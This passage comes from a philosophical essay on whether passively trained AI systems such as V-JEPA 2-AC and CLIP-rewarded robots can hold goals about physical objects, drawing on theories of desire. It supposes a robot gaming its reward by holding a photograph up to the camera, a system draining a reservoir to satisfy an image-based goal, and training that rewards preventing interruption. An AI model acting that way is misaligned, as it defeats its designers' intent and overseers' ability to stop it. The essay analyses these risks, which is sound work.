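| Move while holding a cup | 75% | 15% |
| Move while holding a box | 75% | 70% |
| Pick up and place a cup | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up and place a box | 65% | 10% |

Octo was trained on over a million robot recordings and V-JEPA 2-AC on about 23,000, so more recorded action was not enough to make Octo better. But the two systems also differ in design, and the number of trials was small. With 20 trials, a 65% success rate is compatible with a true rate from about 43% to 82%. V-JEPA 2-AC succeeded more often at placing cups than at grasping them, which may be due to chance. It also had more help with placing, because people supplied separate goal images for the grasp, the approach and the final position.

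A second comparison used Cosmos, NVIDIA's video generator, which was trained first on 20 million hours of video and then on the same collection of robot data. In one of the labs, it reached the target position in 80% of trials and grasped the box in 20%, but it never grasped the cup or completed a placing task. It took four minutes to plan each move, even though its planner considered only a tenth as many candidates per round. Considering fewer candidates makes the comparison less fair to Cosmos, but the planning time shows why predicting vectors is more practical than generating video for this kind of planning.

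V-JEPA 2-AC often failed because its movements were imprecise. The robot grasped a cup by putting one finger inside and gripping the rim, so a small error made it miss. To grasp a box, it had to open its fingers wide enough. In one test of the predictor, the move predicted to end closest to the goal went in the right direction but only about half as far as the correct one. Prediction errors also build up over several steps, and the number of possible action sequences grows exponentially with their length, so the system needed intermediate goal images for longer tasks.

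V-JEPA 2-AC was also sensitive to camera position. It has to infer from the picture which way the arm will move in response to a command, and it often can't do this if the robot's base is out of view. Assran and colleagues tried different camera positions by hand until they found one that worked. O'Regan and Noë's engineers would have pressed a lever and watched which way the arm went. V-JEPA 2-AC predicts each move from the current picture and the state of the arm, and has no procedure for making a test movement to find out where the camera is. This is a gap in its sensorimotor knowledge that enactivists would expect.

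The results still count strongly against the claim that a system must learn by acting before it can deal with objects. People operated the arm in all of the robot recordings, so V-JEPA 2-AC's training was passive. The encoder stayed frozen, so the robot data couldn't change how the model encoded cups and boxes. Its encoding of them came from video and images, and it was good enough to guide a robot that picked up cups in unfamiliar labs.

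### Later systems

Garrido and Nagarajan's latent-action model relies even less on recorded actions. Garrido and colleagues trained the entire world model on web video and used robot data only to train a small controller that converts real commands into latent actions. The controller needed both the command and earlier frames as input, because the latent actions were relative to the camera. The system planned about as well as V-JEPA 2-AC when moving a robot arm to a goal position. It did better at navigation than NoMaD, a model that outputs movements directly, but worse than a world model built for navigation. These are simple tasks, and success at reaching a position doesn't show that the system could grasp a cup.

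Other recent systems learn to predict video and robot actions together. *What Matters in Designing World Action Models* (2026) compares several designs, including some that choose an action from predicted video and some that predict video from the action. Such a model can still make the mistake about the lamp. *On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models* (2026) shows that a perfect model of how actions and outcomes occur together gives the probability of an outcome when people happen to take an action. Treating that probability as the effect of the action requires further assumptions.

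It is hard to tell how often current systems make such mistakes. Yu and colleagues reviewed how researchers evaluate world models for robots and found that few studies test the effects of interventions or look for errors that a planner would exploit. Mei, Yin and colleagues (2026) report in *Robotic Video World Models* that video models still make objects appear, vanish or deform in impossible ways and have trouble following instructions in longer videos. A realistic generated video of a robot picking up a cup is therefore weak evidence that the model can predict what the robot's commands would do.

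### How passive are current models?

Some vision-language models now choose what to look at. OpenAI's o3, released in 2025, can crop, enlarge and rotate a picture while it works on a question. Cropping helps when a model receives a reduced copy of a large photograph. If the photograph is 4,032 pixels wide and the copy is 336, a digit 36 pixels tall shrinks to 3 pixels and becomes unreadable. Cropping the original around the digit restores the detail, which the model can use to decide where to look next.

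When a model crops or enlarges an image, its action changes its input, and the new input guides its next action. This resembles the eye movements that Hein thought might be the basis of visually guided behavior. But because the model is exploring a photograph, it can enlarge a picture of a cup to reveal a crack in the glaze but cannot see the cup's far side.

Reinforcement learning with tools makes training active. A model might write a program, run it, read the error message and try again, and training then strengthens the choices that led to success. Lampinen and colleagues describe tool use as a clear case of acting on the world, and note that many deployed language models also receive some active training. But most of the consequences are in files, web pages and test results, so a coding model may learn a great deal about what its commands do to a database without ever moving a cup. Embodiment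 critics can still object that such a model hasn't learned by handling physical objects, though they can no longer say it has never learned from the results of its own actions.

Vision-language-action models come closest to what the critics ask for. They take in images and instructions and produce robot movements, and the leading ones build on vision-language models, according to Mei and colleagues. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that training these models couples perception, action and success, but this description fits some training methods better than others. When a model learns by copying human demonstrations, its error depends on how far its movements differ from the demonstrator's. Nobody carries out the model's movements during this training, so the error doesn't reflect whether the model would have dropped a cup. For this reason, Pezzulo and colleagues describe such models as still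 largely passive.

Some robot systems learn from their own actions. Among those surveyed by Yu and colleagues, DayDreamer learns on real robots, and PlayWorld builds its world model from a robot's autonomous play. Several others train a vision-language-action model inside a video world model, which is cheaper and safer than letting a robot fail in a real kitchen. The vision-language-action model chooses its own actions, but the world model predicts their consequences. If the world model had learned from silent footage of the first house, it would show a lit lamp after 90% of presses, and the vision-language-action model would learn to press a switch that does nothing, a mistake it could discover only by trying a real lamp.

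## Can a system that has never acted have a goal about a physical object?

Suppose the kitchen network also has a state that becomes active when a cup is full. Engineers could connect this state to a program that records the time whenever a full cup is in view, or to a robot arm that pours tea while the state is inactive. The state is about a full cup in both devices, but only the robot has anything like a goal of filling one.

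Philosophers describe the difference as one of direction of fit. Lauria and Deonna's collection *The Nature of Desire* (2017) explains that beliefs should fit the world, while the world should fit our desires. If the cup is empty but the log lists it as full, someone should correct the log. If the robot's target is a full cup, the empty cup has to be filled.

A goal therefore needs a motivating role as well as content. Theories of reference deal with the content. The dispute about the motivating role is mostly about desire. Lauria and Deonna say that most philosophers since Hume have assumed that a desire is essentially an inclination to act. If that assumption is right, an embodiment critic could accept that a passively trained model represents cups and still doubt that a system that has never acted could want anything done with one.

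### Wanting snow without being able to act

The philosopher Galen Strawson challenged that assumption in *Mental Reality* (1994) with a story about the Weather Watchers, intelligent creatures who live rooted to the ground and take a deep interest in the local weather. They have sensations, emotions and beliefs, and they think of the world as an objective place laid out in space. But they lack the physiology for any behavior, and they can't start a train of thought on purpose. Strawson thinks they can still want the weather to be one way and not another, even though they know they have no influence on it.

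The story of the Weather Watchers doesn't help with premise 2 of the argument against AI risk, the claim that grounded representation requires a sensorimotor loop, because Strawson stipulates that they can think about clouds. An enactivist would ask how creatures that have never turned their heads came to think of a cloud as something far away. The story bears on desire only if we grant that they can have such thoughts.

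In their chapter of *The Nature of Desire*, Sabine Döring and Bahadir Eker argue that anyone who desires something is disposed to do whatever they think would help bring it about. They count mental acts as well as bodily ones, and they regard the disposition as necessary for desire but not sufficient. Someone can have the disposition without ever acting on it. One of their examples, from Timothy Schroeder, is an ancient Greek mathematician who badly wants π to be irrational. He knows he can do nothing about it, but if he came to think that some action would help, he would presumably take it.

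The Weather Watchers are a harder case, because they couldn't act no matter what they came to think. Döring and Eker imagine a Weather Watcher called Wendy, who longs for snow and dislikes rain, and compare two statements about her.

- If Wendy thought that imagining snow would bring snow, and she were able to make herself imagine things, she would imagine snow.
- If Wendy thought that imagining rain would bring rain, and she were able to make herself imagine things, she would imagine rain.

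On the standard theory of such conditionals, both are trivially true, because only a possible situation in which the "if" part holds could make them false, and for Wendy there are none. Döring and Eker reject that result because the first statement seems true and the second false, a difference they attribute to Wendy's present state of mind. They conclude that she has a disposition to act that can never show itself.

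They still deny that Wendy has a desire, because in their view nobody can desire something while convinced that nothing they could do would help bring it about. Wendy is convinced of this about snow, so they say she only wishes for it. English has a similar distinction, since we say "I wish he were here" but not "I want that he were here".

Wendy's two statements suggest a test for machines. We can ask what a network that only writes captions would do if it had an arm and could predict which movements fill cups. Engineers could connect the network's full-cup state so that the arm pours while the state is inactive, or so that the arm tips the cup out while the state is active. The network's parameters would be the same either way. On this theory, the network has no goal about cups because nothing in it determines whether the arm would fill cups or empty them, not because it has never acted.

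V-JEPA 2-AC, by contrast, plans a robot's moves towards a picture of the desired result. Suppose engineers give it a picture of a cup on a shelf but leave the arm switched off. Its training was passive, so it has never moved anything. Yet if someone switched the arm on, it would choose moves that it predicts will bring the scene closer to the picture. So even under a theory that ties desire to action more tightly than most, a desire requires a present state that would push behavior one way rather than another, but no past action.

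### How far can a disposition stretch?

Almost everything has a disposition to do almost anything if we can add any condition we like. *Whimsical Desires* (Milligan, 2007) gives the example of someone disposed to applaud at the end of *Tristan und Isolde*. A pile of the same chemicals would also applaud if someone first arranged it into that person. To block such claims, Milligan adopts a rule from Strawson that the conditions that trigger a disposition can't include turning the thing into an agent.

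Milligan adds his own rule that the conditions can't include new beliefs about what is desirable or about which acts would work. Otherwise Gandhi would count as disposed to commit murder, because he would have tried it if he had come to believe murder was desirable. Someone who would act only after such a change has, at most, a disposition to acquire a disposition. Both of Wendy's statements give her a new belief about what would work and a new ability to act, so by Milligan's standards they reveal no disposition she has now.

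The part of Milligan's rule about which acts would work seems too strict. A prisoner who wants to get out would use the key under the mat if she learned it was there, and we would ordinarily say she is already disposed to leave. Strawson's rule is more plausible, and it matters more for AI. A captioning network that would fill cups if someone gave it an arm and a target has no disposition to fill them yet, because the added parts would make it an agent. V-JEPA 2-AC with its arm switched off is harder to classify. It already has a planner and a target, which makes it more like a paralyzed person, whom Milligan still counts as an agent with dispositions.

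Milligan also argues directly that some desires involve no disposition to act. Suppose your best friend has written a paper claiming that some strange stuff on a distant planet is H₂O. You don't care about the planet, but you want your friend to be right, so once you understand the paper, you want the stuff to be H₂O. Milligan says this desire has "a borrowed seriousness". Döring and Eker would presumably call it a wish, since you know you can't affect the answer. Either way, the attitude is about stuff you have never touched and never will. Neither side suggests that you must have acted on an object to want something to be true of it.

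### Does wanting require feeling?

The Weather Watchers offer less support for AI goals than they seem to, because Strawson gives them feelings. According to Roughley's *Wanting and Affect*, Strawson considers desire more closely related to pleasure and displeasure than to action. Strawson's chapter *‘Mental’*, also from *Mental Reality*, defines a mental being as one that can have experiences and holds that only such beings can have mental properties. On this definition, a machine without experiences has no mental abilities, and so presumably no desires, even if it can sort circles from squares and its internal workings closely resemble ours. Strawson leaves open whether a future machine could have experiences, and says he is setting out an intuition, not arguing for it.

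Roughley accepts Strawson's case against tying desire to action and applies the same method to feeling. He imagines Disaffected Weather Watchers, who have lost the capacity for pleasure and displeasure but still set standards for the weather and note whether it meets them. If we can imagine wanting without action, Roughley sees no reason why we can't also imagine it without feeling.

He also goes through the ways in which feeling might define desire.

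- Locke thought that to want something is to feel uneasy without it. But a person planning the first day of a holiday doesn't search herself for discomfort.
- Perhaps we want whatever we expect to enjoy. But people want their children to do well after their own deaths, and someone may want a cold shower only for the sake of his health.
- Moritz Schlick tied wanting to the pleasure of imagining something. But people enjoy imagining things that would horrify them if they happened.
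- Perhaps to want something is to be such that you would feel pleasure on coming to believe it had happened. In that case we would have to discover most of our wants by observing ourselves, whereas we usually just know what we want.

Döring and Eker give a shorter counterexample to the last proposal. A person may very much want to attend a relative's funeral without being disposed to take any pleasure in it.

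These arguments are convincing against any view on which every desire involves a feeling. They are weaker against the claim that only a creature with some feelings can want anything, because nearly all the examples are of people, who do have feelings. Only the example of the Disaffected Weather Watchers bears on that claim, and someone who shares Strawson's intuition can deny that the Watchers want anything.

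Roughley himself, following Anthony Kenny, proposes that to want something is to have an attitude that one could express with "Let it be the case that". He treats action and pleasure as typical effects of this attitude rather than parts of it. But he insists that anything that wants must also have beliefs, because only something with a conception of what is the case can require that things be otherwise.

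A machine could meet this criterion without feeling anything. But it is hard to say what would make a state a standard if the state had no effects. The Disaffected Weather Watchers note whether it snows, but so does a weather station, and a weather station doesn't favor snow. Roughley lists other effects of wanting, such as noticing relevant information and daydreaming, but he thinks we can imagine wanting without any of them. Without these effects, nothing seems to distinguish "let it snow" from the mere thought of snow. Dispositions are the obvious candidate for the difference, at least in a machine without feelings.

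The critics' argument may not need desires in the full sense. In *Pleasure and Desire*, which summarizes part of his 2025 book *Explaining Our Actions*, Carruthers holds that desires involving feeling are quite distinct from goal states, and that many philosophers confuse the two. If he is right, a machine might have goal states without desires of that kind. A machine that drains a reservoir because its planner's target is an empty reservoir does the same damage whether or not it feels anything.

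Warren Quinn's example of Radioman, which Döring and Eker also examine, illustrates a similar point. Radioman turns on every radio he finds switched off, although he doesn't want to hear anything and sees nothing good in doing it. Many philosophers conclude that he has no genuine desire, because a desire has to present its object as good in some way. Döring and Eker reject that requirement. They object, among other things, that the version requiring a belief that the object is good would exclude dogs and infants, who surely want to play ball. Radioman turns the radios on whether or not he has a genuine desire to do so.

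### Teaching a simulated robot to kneel

*Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning* (Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues, 2023) shows how a passively trained model can supply a target for another system to pursue. The researchers wanted a simulated humanoid robot to learn poses such as kneeling. In reinforcement learning, someone normally has to write a formula that rewards the right behavior or collect a lot of human judgments, and it is hard to write a formula for kneeling in terms of joint angles. For the reward, they used CLIP, the network that learned to match images with captions, without further training.

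They wrote the sentence "a humanoid robot kneeling". At each step of the simulation, a controller moved the robot's joints, the software rendered a picture of the result, and CLIP compared the picture with the sentence. The reward was the cosine similarity of the two vectors,

R(s) = (T · I(s)) / (‖T‖ ‖I(s)‖),

where s is the state of the simulation, T is CLIP's vector for the sentence and I(s) is its vector for the picture of that state. A standard learning algorithm then adjusted the controller to earn more reward.

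Suppose a picture of the robot standing scores 0.20 and a picture of it kneeling scores 0.29. Each attempt lasted 100 steps, so a controller that stands throughout gets 20 points, ignoring the algorithm's discount on later rewards. One that stands for 20 steps and then kneels for 80 gets 4 + 23.2 = 27.2. Movements that lead to kneeling earn more, and training makes them more likely, so nobody has to show the controller how to kneel.

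Rocamonde and colleagues tried eight poses. For each pose, one of the researchers watched 100 recordings of the trained robot and counted a recording as a success if the robot held the pose for at least half of the time steps.

| Pose | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Kneeling | 100% |
| Lotus position | 100% |
| Standing up | 100% |
| Arms raised | 100% |
| Side splits | 100% |
| Hands on hips | 64% |
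| Arms crossed | 0% |
| Standing on one leg | 0% |

The researchers suspect that standing on one leg may be impossible for this robot because its feet are round. A robot with its arms crossed or its hands on its hips looks much like one just standing, and they think CLIP couldn't reliably tell such poses apart. They also admit that their way of judging success was basic and might be biased.

With the largest publicly available CLIP model, the robot knelt in every attempt, and with three smaller versions it never did. To measure the quality of the reward from each model, Rocamonde and colleagues had a person label pictures as kneeling or not, then calculated the correlation ρ between CLIP's scores and the labels. They converted this to a distance, √((1 − ρ)/2), which is 0 for perfect agreement, 0.5 for a correlation of 0.5, and about 0.71 for no correlation. The distance shrank gradually as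 the models grew, so a small improvement in the reward can evidently take a robot from failing every time to succeeding every time.

The look of the simulation mattered too. With its original colors and camera, the robot learned to kneel in only 36% of attempts. More realistic colors raised this to 91%, and a better camera position to 100%. In a simpler task, a car had to reach the top of a hill. Training failed when the software drew the scene as an abstract diagram but succeeded when the hill looked like a mountain.

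Rocamonde and colleagues also tried to remove irrelevant features of the picture from the score. They wrote a neutral sentence, "a humanoid robot", and used the direction from its vector to the vector for the kneeling sentence to represent what kneeling adds. They then shrank the parts of the picture's vector outside that direction. This brought the scores closer to the human labels, especially for the smaller models, but the three poses that had failed still failed.

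CLIP is an old model, and Rocamonde and colleagues expected larger models to overcome most of these failures. Its failure to recognize crossed arms is therefore weak evidence about the vision-language models of 2026. The experiment's design is still useful because it separates the two parts of a goal. CLIP had never acted, and it learned nothing from the robot's attempts because its parameters stayed fixed. The controller did all the acting, and the score was its only information about what kneeling was.

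### Is the target a posture or a picture?

CLIP scores only the rendered picture of the robot, so two simulation states that look identical to the camera earn the same reward, even if the robot is kneeling in one and hanging in the air with its legs folded in the other. The rules for judging success excluded "kneeling in the air", so Rocamonde and colleagues cared about the posture itself. But the person applying those rules also watched videos, and might have mistaken a hanging robot for a kneeling one too.

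This is again the question of whether a state represents cups or pixels, but here the answer affects what a system does. Sensitivity to colors and camera position doesn't settle it, because people also misjudge postures in bad light or from a bad angle, and we don't conclude that they have no thoughts about postures. A useful test has to separate the posture from its appearance, which is easy in a simulation because the software records every joint angle and every contact with the floor.

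Researchers could first test the judge, CLIP, by showing it the same posture from many angles and in many colors, along with different postures that look alike from one angle. If a kneeling robot scores 0.29 from the side and 0.23 from behind, while a standing robot scores 0.25 from the side, the score depends more on the view than on the posture. If every kneeling picture scored higher than every standing one, that would be much stronger evidence that the score tracks posture.

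Suppose the robot could cheat by pulling a life-size photograph of a kneeling robot in front of the camera, and the photograph scored 0.31 per step. Over 100 steps, hiding behind the photograph would earn 31 points, two more than kneeling the whole time. Successful training would then produce a robot that stands behind the photograph. The formula almost guarantees this result because it includes posture only as it appears in the picture, so the reward alone specifies an appearance.

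The controller's target may differ from the reward's. After training, switching CLIP off would not change the controller's behavior, because it no longer uses the reward. If it learned to kneel when there was no photograph to hide behind, it might ignore one that appeared later. Its target would then be a posture, even though the reward specified only a picture. Or it might have neither target and just run through a fixed series of movements. Researchers could test for this by starting the robot face down or hanging a weight on one leg. If the controller finds another way to get the robot onto its knees, a goal of kneeling explains its behavior better than any fixed series of movements.

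Rocamonde and colleagues ran none of these tests. They left open how reliable such rewards remain when a learner optimizes strongly for them, and they recommended independent monitoring of systems trained this way. They describe earlier work by Du and colleagues, who trained a vision-language model to judge whether a robot had succeeded but didn't use its judgments to train a controller, so that work doesn't answer the question either.

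Better judges would narrow the gap between looking like kneeling and actually kneeling. With three cameras around the robot and a reward equal to the lowest of the three scores, one photograph is no longer enough. Each added view makes faking harder relative to kneeling, though a system that could alter the camera signals could still cheat. But more cameras don't give the system people's understanding that something can look right and be wrong. A person who wants a cup of tea won't accept a picture of one, however good. Roughley's requirement that wanting depends on belief seems right here. CLIP has one score for how well a picture fits a sentence and no separate state that represents whether the picture is genuine.

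Even if every test favored the posture, it would be the posture of a simulated robot. But engineers could use the same score to train a real robot in front of a camera. The target would then concern a physical body, and the same tests would apply.

### Does anything have to matter to the system?

Enactivists who tie meaning to an organism's survival would say that these tests don't show that the robot has a goal. On their view, kneeling doesn't matter to the robot because it loses nothing by standing up. People chose the sentence and the reward, so the goal belongs to those people.

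This objection is about why a system holds a goal, and that can vary while the goal stays the same. Roughley mentions cleaners who empty an office bin because their boss told them to. Someone else set the standard, and they may take no pleasure in meeting it, but they are still trying to bring about an empty bin. If one cleaner works for wages and another out of pride, their goals have the same content.

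An enactivist can answer that the cleaners have needs, and that only a creature with concerns of its own can take on anyone else's. They can also argue that needs do help determine what a mental state is about, as hunger does for a frog that hunts flies. The kneeling robot has no such need, and it did turn out to be unclear whether its target was a posture or a picture.

That second argument identifies a real problem, but needs aren't the only solution. Hunger helps because a frog that snaps at something that only looks like food stays hungry. A training procedure can likewise penalize a controller for accepting photographs, misleading angles and legs folded in the air. Needs also don't guarantee the right result, since a hungry person may reach for wax fruit.

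Needs might affect how firmly a system holds a goal. An animal that stops eating dies, whereas the robot will learn a new pose if engineers give it a new sentence. This is a reason to expect some artificial goals to be easier to change, but they could still cause harm before anyone changes them. A training procedure could also reward a system for preventing interruptions, even if the system has no needs.

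### Which premise fails?

The kneeling robot is a problem for premise 2 because it is unclear which system the premise is about. If it is about CLIP, a network that has never taken part in a loop supplied the content of the target, at least on theories of reference that allow CLIP's states to be about robots and postures. If it is about CLIP and the controller together, the combination did take part in a loop, though a simulated one. Then premise 3, that a disembodied AI system has taken part in no such loop, is false for any system that developers train this way. A critic could insist on a real body, but it would be odd if a controller had no goal while practicing in simulation and acquired one as soon as engineers copied it unchanged into a robot.

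The theories of desire don't support premise 2 either. On Döring and Eker's account, desire requires a disposition to pursue a target, which a system can have before it first moves. On Roughley's, it requires a standard and the capacity for belief. Neither account mentions a history of action. A critic who follows Strawson can say that an AI system without experiences has no desires, and one who follows the biological enactivists can say that nothing matters to it. Both reach a version of the critics' conclusion, but only by replacing premise 2 with a claim about feelings or needs. A system that had spent years in a sensorimotor loop would also fail their tests if it had no feelings or needs.

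Premise 1, that dangerous goals require grounded representations of the physical world, is also doubtful. Suppose a system's only goal is to make the image from a camera above a reservoir show a dry bed. It could do this by taping a photograph over the lens or by opening the valves. If it controls the valves and can't reach the camera, it will drain the reservoir. This would cause the same flood downstream as a goal about the water itself. Premise 1 is plausible for goals that someone would describe as being about the reservoir, but whether a goal causes harm doesn't depend on how it is described.

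The controller initially lacked competence. CLIP could recognize kneeling well enough to score it, but couldn't show the controller how to bend a knee without falling over. The controller learned that from 100,000 attempts of its own, totaling 10 million simulated steps. V-JEPA 2-AC relied on recorded actions instead. To pursue a target well, a system must be able to predict what its actions will do, which ordinary video often doesn't reveal. It also needs some control over the relevant part of the world, a measure of success that is hard to exploit, and a way to notice when a plan has failed and try another. Action, or at least a record of someone's actions, contributes far more to these abilities than to determining what the goal is about.
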